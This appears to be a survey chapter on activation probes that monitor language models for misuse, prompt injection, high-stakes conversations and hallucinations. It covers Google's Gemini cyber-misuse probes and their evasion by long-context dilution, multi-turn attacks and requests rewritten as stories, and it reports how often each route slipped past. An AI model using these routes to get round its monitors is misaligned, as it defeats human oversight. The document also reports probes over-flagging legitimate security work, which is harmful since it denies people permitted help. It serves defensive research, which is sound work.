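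### Asking the model to classify first

David and colleagues added neutral text. *Prompted to Discriminate*, by two of the same researchers (David and Fomin, 2026), examines which text to add. Tillman and Mossing (2025) had found that a probe on GPT-4o generalised better when the prompt described the classification task. This method is called prompted probing. TalkTuner's unfinished sentence about the user serves a similar purpose.

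David and Fomin told the model to begin its response by naming the input's class, malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, so the model never had to write the response. They trained probes on 13 datasets, holding out one at a time for testing. For nine of the datasets, they compared the malicious texts with a shared set of benign ones. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which started higher.

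Surprisingly, the labels didn't need to mean anything. When the instruction offered the classes "A" and "B" and gave no criterion, the gains were 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An irrelevant remark about the ocean did nothing for Llama or Qwen, though it gave Gemma 1.3 points. Meaningful labels mattered more at a strict threshold. These are the average shares of attacks caught at 1% false positives across the nine datasets:

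| Model | Nothing added | Classes "A" and "B" | Classes "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The last column is the study's most useful result for a developer, because it shows that adding a single sentence more than doubled the number of unfamiliar attacks caught in one model and raised it by two thirds in another. Even so, the best of the three probes misses about half. Results vary more between individual datasets. With the "malicious" and "benign" instruction, the Llama probe caught 94% of AdvBench, but the Qwen probe caught 0.5% of attempts to extract a password, fewer than with nothing added.

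Nobody yet knows why an empty classification helps. In Gemma, the directions separating malicious from benign text were nearly orthogonal from one dataset to the next, and the added text brought them close together. But almost any added text did this, so the closer alignment can't explain why classification in particular works. David and Fomin suggest testing the method on a label unrelated to safety, to see whether it makes activations easier to read in general or only draws on the model's safety training. Their inputs were single chat messages, so the gains may not carry over to agents, long conversations, tables or code. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

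### The researcher and the attacker

A better probe would still inherit the datasets' definition of malice. AdvBench labels each of its requests malicious no matter who sends it, yet safety researchers send these requests to chatbots all the time, to test them. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as a function of three things:

```
H = h(T, I, C)
```

T is the text, I is the sender's intent, and C is the context, including whether the sender is authorised. A probe has access to I and C only to the extent that the conversation reveals them.

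Schwarz tested how well probes distinguish purposes when the text expresses them. He had language models write pairs of requests similar in topic and form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or authorised defence, and reviewed every pair by hand. He trained probes for five open models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to his main set of 70 pairs. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad test data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The probe for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weakened refusals flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

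The same probes rarely blocked prompts from XSTest, a standard set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang's probes had flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. A probe that passes XSTest may therefore still block security professionals' work.

The probes picked up some information about purpose, since they scored the harmful request in a pair higher 83% to 93% of the time. But the topic also affected both scores, so a legitimate question about malware could outscore a harmful request about something else, and no single threshold worked well for all the pairs. Probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs separated the two kinds of request in all three models he tried. The expressed purpose is therefore decodable, but training a probe to tell AdvBench from Alpaca does little to make it use that information.

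The conversation contains much of the context needed to recognise a prompt injection. If a user asks only for a summary of an email and the email contains an instruction to transfer money, that instruction is an attack, and the model can compare it with the user's request. For a direct request, the deciding fact may be outside the conversation. An attacker can claim to be responding to an authorised security incident in the same words as someone who really is. A company might be able to check the claim against its customer records, but a probe has access only to the text of the request.

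## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google runs probes on real users' requests despite these weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the main public account of probes in a leading chatbot. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems and, to a lesser extent, ordinary coding questions.

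Companies use probes to save money. Checking every request with a second language model as capable as the first may double the bill, while a probe adds very little to it.

### A short passage in a long input

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so a user can hide one harmful request among several libraries of code. A probe has to turn a million activations into one score, and the usual ways of doing this miss the harmful passage.

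Most of the Gemini probes first pass each token's activation through a small MLP. They then compute two numbers for token j: a value v[j], which is high for harmful content, and a weight a[j], which sets how much the token counts. The designs differ in how they combine these numbers:

```
averaging:      score = (v[1] + … + v[n]) / n
attention:      score = Σ a[j]·v[j] / Σ a[j],   where a[j] = exp(q·y[j])
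MultiMax:       score = the largest v[j]
rolling means:  score = the largest value of  Σ a[j]·v[j] / Σ a[j]
                over all windows of 10 consecutive tokens
```

Here y[j] is the MLP's output for token j, and q is a direction learned in training. A full probe has several sets of these directions, called heads, and adds up their scores.

Suppose an input contains ten harmful tokens in a row, each with value 5 and weight e⁵ (about 148), and every other token has value −1 and weight 1. The probe flags any input that scores above 0.

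| Input length in tokens | Averaging | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 4.96 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | −0.94 | 2.60 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging already fails at 1,000 tokens. Attention works on longer inputs because it gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one, but this ratio stays fixed as the number of harmless tokens grows. Beyond about 7,400 tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful passage and the score turns negative. Taking the maximum avoids this because extra harmless tokens cannot lower it.

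But harmless tokens can raise a MultiMax score. The more tokens an input has, the more likely it is that one of them has a high value by chance, and an input can have a million. Suppose a harmless token has value 6, its neighbours have value −1, and all of them have weight 1. MultiMax scores the input 6 and flags it, while the best ten-token window containing that token averages only −0.3. A rolling mean therefore flags an input only if it has several suspicious tokens close together, or one with a very large weight.

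These designs add little work even for very long inputs. An attention probe doesn't have to store every earlier token, since it can update a running average as each one arrives:

```
new average = old average + b · (v[new] − old average)
b = a[new] / (sum of all weights so far, including a[new])
```

The rolling version also keeps the last ten values and weights, and the highest window score so far.

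### Tests on cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training texts: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They didn't train their main probes on long inputs. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

The researchers took the test data from different sources than the training data or built it differently. The ordinary harmless prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. For long inputs, the researchers surrounded requests with public code, and the harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also included harmless security questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, and conversations that start innocently and become malicious. To test disguised attacks,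 they applied known jailbreaks to the short requests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite others as stories. A language model then checked that the replies to the stories were still harmful, so that requests that had lost their harmful meaning wouldn't count as successful attacks.

The table compares three probes with two Gemini models that the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Error rate | Linear, averaging | Attention | Rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
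|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long inputs | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
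| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| *Weighted error* | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The new design largely solved the problem of length. Neither probe was trained on long attacks, but the rolling-means probe missed only 3% of them, fewer than Flash or Pro did, while the attention probe missed 88%. MultiMax confirmed the weakness in the example above. One version missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those inputs. The paper says at one point that ordinary attention flags too many long inputs, but in its results the attention probe flagged no long harmless inputs and missed most of the long attacks.

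An alternative to the new designs was to train an attention probe on long inputs. This probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many million-token texts don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. The new designs may be unnecessary for tasks where the training and test texts are similar. On public datasets where both came from the same source, ordinary attention probes did as well as any other design.

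The rolling-means probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Flash, which isn't surprising after only 41 training examples. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The published false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably contained only 61 harmless conversations. That makes the rates imprecise, since each mistake added 1.6 percentage points.

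The probe did worst on attacks disguised as stories, missing 42% of them. It did better than the Gemini models on known jailbreaks, so it doesn't struggle with disguised attacks in general. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Which detector was better?

The last row of the table is a weighted average of the error rates. Flagging ordinary requests counts ten times as much as missing attacks and 25 times as much as flagging harmless questions about security. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much Google wants to avoid interrupting ordinary users.

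Flash and Pro both beat every probe on this measure, although the paper claims that one version of the rolling-means probe, with a weighted error of 2.50%, "outperforms all LLMs". But the order depends on the weights. In an earlier analysis, where missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the selected rolling-means probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). At the threshold that gave this result, the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories. The researchers changed the weights because this approach missed so many attacks, which seems the right decision. Still, the earlier result shows that a detector can be "comparable to a language model" even if few people would want to rely on it alone.

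Small differences in weighted error also mean little because the uncertainty is large. For example, the rolling-means probe was statistically tied with one found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax. AlphaEvolve's improvement on the test data was smaller than its progress during the search had suggested, partly because some designs had scored well by luck.

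### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe and a language model can work together in a cascade. The probe scores every request and the model checks only those in the middle:

```
score ≤ t₁:        treat as harmless
t₁ < score < t₂:   ask the language model
score ≥ t₂:        treat as an attack
```

With t₁ = −2 and t₂ = 3, for example, requests that score −4 or 5 need no second check, but one that scores 1 goes to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart uses more compute because the language model checks more requests.

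According to Kramár and colleagues, the rolling-means probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. Sending uncertain cases to Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. They give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and say that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some requests that Flash would have got wrong.

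The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also chose the points on their cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting.

Anthropic has also studied probes for detecting misuse. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to check conversations, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifiers, and the paper suggests that such probes could be the first stage of a cascade.

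### What Google discloses about the deployment

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They also thank a Google team for adding probes to the live system.

The paper does not specify which design Google deployed, which products use it, where the threshold is, or whether a language model checks uncertain cases. It gives no figures for how many live requests the probes flag or how many of those are real attacks. It also doesn't explain what happens to a flagged request, except that the system can apply a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing the reply. A user whose question about network security is refused can't tell from the paper whether a probe was responsible.

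The experiments covered only what users send to the model. A probe on Gemini's replies could catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, and the researchers call this an important next step.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, even when the user means well. If someone asks for medical or investment advice, for example, a mistake by the chatbot would matter more than usual.

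The researchers had GPT-4o write the training conversations and rate how much was at stake in each, from 1 to 10. They discarded conversations rated 4 to 7, those GPT-4o rated with low confidence, and those that revealed the stakes through words such as "trivial". The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. An attention probe did best on the development data, and a probe that averaged over tokens was close behind. A probe that read only the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

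The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, messages about mental health and conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies. The probes had been trained on invented conversations but transferred well, with an average AUROC above 0.91. However, GPT-4o labelled the test data too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases, so the result shows that a probe can reproduce GPT-4o's judgement of clear cases. People who checked samples largely agreed with that judgement, sometimes more than they agreed with one another.

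At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. But the probe used about a million times less compute than the language models it matched. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to be the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects users, but probes make good first filters.

The cascade sent conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. It often matched the language model's accuracy with a half to a third of the compute, but it did not beat the strongest model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the probe's intended setting also improved the probe, and with more of them it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B.

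Some of the probe's errors resemble the shortcuts found in malicious-intent probes. It rated a question about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request to promote "responsible money laundering".

### Ninety attacks and a thousand false alarms

Most of these tests contain far more attacks or high-stakes conversations than real traffic does. McKenzie's test sets, for example, are half high-stakes. When a detector's target is rare, most of its alarms are false, even at a very low false-positive rate.

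Suppose a company handles one million conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and its probe catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, where r is the share of conversations that are malicious:

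```
share of alarms that are real =
    r × detection rate / (r × detection rate + (1 − r) × false-positive rate)
```

A detection rate of 100% would barely help, since it would add ten true alarms to a thousand false ones. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. Kramár and colleagues' rolling-means probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, seven times the rate in this example. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 7,000 false alarms.

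Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the user, the company denies a thousand people a legitimate answer to stop 90 attacks. If it only triggers a second check, the company makes a thousand extra calls to a language model. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real attacks and clears 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 81 real alarms and 50 false ones, so most of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the second check is still that accurate on cases the probe got wrong, which may not be true, because both may flag the same harmless questions.

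By the same arithmetic, a larger share of a probe's alarms are correct when the event it detects is more common. If 5% of conversations were high-stakes, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe would correctly flag about 21,500 in a million and wrongly flag about 9,500. About 69% of its alarms would be correct, even though its false-positive rate is ten times that of the example above.

### Alarms for agents

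Agents make false alarms harder to control because one task gives a monitor many chances to raise one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether good probe scores lead to usable alarms. If each step of a harmless task has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

At 5% per step, this comes to 40% over ten steps. Errors in a real task are probably related, which would usually lower the total, but a developer can't calculate that total from the rate per step alone.

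Gao's main experiment used an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B that had just read a prompt injection. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts. He chose thresholds on separate cases, aiming to keep false alarms to 5% or 10% of cases.

One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was stricter than necessary. The main probe, which read a single token, had too loose a threshold at the 10% setting. It caught 53% of those cases but raised false alarms in 19% of the harmless ones, nearly twice the limit, because the test cases differed from those Gao had used to set the threshold.

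Like the typing errors, these results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. They don't show that alarms for agents must fail, because the test covered only one small model and one kind of attack, with fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned on.

A strict limit also requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α, a developer needs at least this many independent harmless cases to set a threshold:

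```
m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)
```

Gao's procedure requires at least 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 2,995 for the 0.1% in the example of a million conversations. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case. In a second experiment, on customer-management software, Gao had only 23 suitable cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

Gao also reanalysed the high-stakes data from McKenzie's study, with better results. At the 5% setting, a classifier that used only the words caught 38% of high-stakes conversations. Adding activations raised this to 64%, with an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%, but this was still below the 80% Gao had required.

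### The same probe on different hardware settings

A probe can also give the same input slightly different scores, although using a threshold assumes the score is fixed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together (the batch size). Batches change constantly in a busy service, so the activations a probe reads may differ slightly from those it was trained on.

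*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise spam or positive film reviews, then compared their classifications of the same texts under different batch sizes and number formats.

| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
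|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

About one verdict in 1,300 changed at the end of the prompt. Probes on the model's replies were less stable, mainly because the replies themselves changed. A language model often has two next tokens that are almost equally likely, and a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen. From then on, the probe runs on different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone changed the token at position 20 in 25% of the replies. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts.

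Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy, which changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average at the 20th token because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The monitor could still flag a user's request on one run and pass it on the next.

Google's published probes read the user's input, where rounding did the least harm in Khatri's tests. If Google extends them to replies, it could store the text and run it through the model again under fixed settings before probing it. Khatri warns that safety probes may be more sensitive than his because they work on harder cases with stricter thresholds. He also notes that large services use bigger batches than the 4 to 16 he tested. He couldn't isolate the effect of hardware because two of the models needed a different graphics processor for 32-bit arithmetic. One combination failed because Gemma-3-4B's activations grew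 too large for the 16-bit float16 format, which left most of the stored values as NaN ("not a number").

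## Auxiliary heads that predict a model's errors and behaviour

Google's published probes read what a user asks for. Developers also want warnings about the reply, especially when a model is about to state something false. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published before ChatGPT came out, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's language models an auxiliary head that estimates, before the model answers a question, how likely the answer is to be right.

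### A head for "I know"

The head outputs P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Knowing has a narrow meaning here, namely the share of the model's attempts that are correct. To measure it, the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head's loss on that question was then

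```
loss = −20 · log(p) − 10 · log(1 − p)
```

which is lowest at p = 20/30, or about 0.67. The definition can also reward luck. If the question is to name any composite number up to 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four.

The researchers read the head at the last token of the question and trained the whole model along with it. They first used only questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and then tested the head on other tasks. AUROC measures how well the head ranks questions, but they also wanted it to be calibrated, which means that when it outputs 0.7, the model is right about 70% of the time. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always outputting 0.5 gives 0.25. These are the results for the largest model, which had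 52 billion weights:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on first four tasks | Brier, trained on first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

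The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its probabilities for them were less accurate. On story completion it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and always predicting 0.5 would have done better. Training on the first four tasks fixed this. But on the maths problems, which were in neither training set, the extra training turned a mostly underconfident head into an overconfident one. Users therefore can't assume that "70% sure" on a new kind of question means the model will be right 70% of the time.

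The head may also be measuring how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size trained on different text. They used trivia questions that only one of the two got right, where self-knowledge should be easiest to see. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. For model B, the averages were 0.409 on A's questions and 0.477 on its own. Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, but only by about 0.06, so it had probably learned mostly general difficulty.

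### Heads that mark invented facts

A single probability per question doesn't show a reader which detail in a long answer is made up. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains detectors that score every token as the model writes it. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by searching the web to check each name, date and citation in a large set of long answers. Anything it could not confirm counted as hallucinated.

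They built one version as a linear probe on a late layer. The other adds LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the layers below, so it changes the model and is a full auxiliary head. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training gradually shifted toward the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

The researchers compared both with measures that need no training. Token entropy is one of these, and it measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

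```
entropy = −Σ p · log(p)
```

Token entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Semantic entropy takes more compute because it requires sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how spread out the groups are. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models.

| Detector | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Trivia, 8B | Trivia, 70B |
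|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Head with LoRA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Entropy does much worse on long answers, probably because a model can phrase a correct sentence in many ways, which adds uncertainty unrelated to the facts. In short trivia answers, nearly all the uncertainty is about the fact itself, and plain entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller model.

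The best head caught 72% of invented details in the larger model's long answers while flagging 10% of the correct ones. In an answer with 50 correct details and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven of the invented details and five of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. Some of the head's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

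Adapters can change how a model writes, so training included a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the 8B head kept an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 53% of the time.

The detectors work almost as well on other models' text. A head trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when the researchers tested it on another model's answers. They conclude that it mostly picks up general signs of factuality. Like the result with Kadavath's two models, this suggests that such a head behaves more like a fact-checker that uses the model's knowledge than a measure of what that particular model knows.

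It is not clear which internal signals a head should read. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) kept the language model frozen and trained a small transformer on the model's attention weights and token probabilities to predict whether each claim it wrote was false. They measured performance by PR-AUC, which summarises what share of flagged claims are false as the detector catches more of the false claims. A random detector's PR-AUC equals the share of all claims that are false. On biographies written by a 7B Mistral model, the head scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the best method that needs no training and 0.29 for guessing. On historical events, which were not in the head's training data, the figures were 0.37, 0.17 and 0.11. Adding the model's activations to the head's inputs lowered its validation score from 0.64 to 0.59, which the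 researchers attributed to overfitting on topic-specific information.

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, found the opposite with a similar design. Their probe, which checks each step of a model's written reasoning, averaged 0.60 across eight datasets when it read activations and 0.56 when it read attention and token probabilities. The activations helped most on planning and general knowledge, although the probe was trained only on maths. With under 10 million weights, it also beat the best of the much larger language models trained to check reasoning steps (0.57), though not on maths, their speciality. The probe worked better when trained on the model's own labels for its steps, made with the correct answer in view, than on labels from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

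### Predicting the answer before the first word

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used linear probes to predict a model's behaviour across its whole reply. They had Llama 3.1-8B explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict that choice. When the probe was confident, the software returned the probe's prediction without having the model write a reply.

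To decide what counts as confident, they used conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold from a predictor's errors on held-out examples. Their version takes the lowest threshold at which the probe was right at least 90% of the time on validation data. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, and a developer compares five thresholds on 20 validation requests:

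| Threshold | Requests at or above it | Predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The developer chooses a threshold of 0.8. If the probe is 85% confident about a new request, the software acts on the prediction. At 75% confidence, the probe abstains and the model replies as usual. If no threshold had reached 90%, the probe would always have abstained.

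Nine out of ten is weak evidence, though. A probe that is right 75% of the time will get at least nine out of ten right in about a quarter of such tests. Ashok and May describe a provable guarantee, but it applies to standard conformal prediction, in which the predictor outputs a set of labels. The guarantee covers how often the set contains the right label, provided that new requests come from the same source as the validation data. Suppose the guaranteed rate is 90%, and 60 of 100 requests get the set "refuse or comply", which can't be wrong. The other 40 get a single label, and 10 of those labels could be wrong without violating the guarantee, so the definite predictions might be only 75% accurate. Ashok and May's version targets the accuracy of definite predictions, which is what a developer needs, but the proof doesn't cover it. On one of their tasks, predicting whether a model would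 follow a required output format, accuracy fell as low as 84%.

The method gives users the answer without the explanation. Across 27 classification datasets, it cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.34 percentage points. On types of data that the probe had not trained on, it cut computation by 81% but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average.

The probe was confident much more often for some behaviours than for others. For 83% of the prompts in a jailbreak dataset, it predicted whether the model would refuse, but it did so for only about 15% of a set of questions, some of which had no known answer. For low-confidence replies, the figure was around 4%.

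The probes were close to chance at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect an error that the model has no information about. Kadavath's head did much better on trivia, but it used a much larger model, and its training changed that model's weights. The questions also differ, because a model may have nothing stored about an obscure trivia question but always has a plausible option to pick in a multiple-choice one.

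### Readings along a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering, which gives a probe many more activations to read. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore tried to predict harmful replies from seven open models using the activations during the prompt and the reasoning.

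Their probe passes each token's activation through a small MLP and keeps the highest value so far for each number in the MLP's output. For a single layer:

```
z[t] = MLP(h[t])
m[t] = max(z[1], …, z[t])      (separately for each number)
p[t] = sigmoid(w·m[t] + b)
```

The weights w can be negative, so the reading p[t] can fall as well as rise. Another small layer combines the results from several layers of the model. A second classifier then uses features of the whole sequence of readings, such as its average, trend, volatility and final value.

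Most of the benefit came before this second step. A probe that read only the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.72 on the main test of harmful replies, and its readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Taking the maximum reading over tokens raised the average AUROC to 0.925, and taking the mean did nearly as well.

The shape of the path then added only 0.005 to 0.02 for five of the seven models on this test, but more than 0.11 for the two Gemma models, whose single readings were weaker. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried all 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the single reading scored below 0.70, the path improved AUROC by 0.217 on average.

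Some of those single readings did worse than chance. On a safety dataset called Aegis, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.31, which means it usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.69. A path classifier trained on Aegis scored 0.93. Part of that gain over the probe may come from correcting the probe's direction, but it can't all come from that, because a classifier trained only on other data still reached 0.80.

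The path made no clear difference in the cases that motivated the work, where the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, the single reading and the path classifier each caught about 40% of them.

Errors in maths were harder to predict. The path improved AUROC by 0.063 on average when the researchers held out one category of problem from a maths dataset, but for five of the models it didn't help on a different dataset. The predictions were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that a faulty solution is unstable from the start, but the readings could equally reflect the difficulty of the problem, since the model may not have made its mistake that early. *ChainUQ* (2026) combines activations with text. A head on a frozen model gives a confidence score, and a second stage adjusts the score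 after checking the written steps for consistency.

### When token probabilities do better

An agent's token probabilities may predict its tool-call errors better than a probe does. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict when an agent would call the wrong tool or fill in the wrong details. They trained the probes on normal tasks and tested them on held-out tasks under normal conditions and three kinds of attack. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, followed by the AUROC for the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call.

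| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher than the probe in all twelve cells, including those without an attack. But after correction for the study's 72 comparisons, only six differences were significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe did worse than guessing. Agreement among four sampled tool calls, average token log-probability and entropy each beat the probe there on both of the study's metrics.

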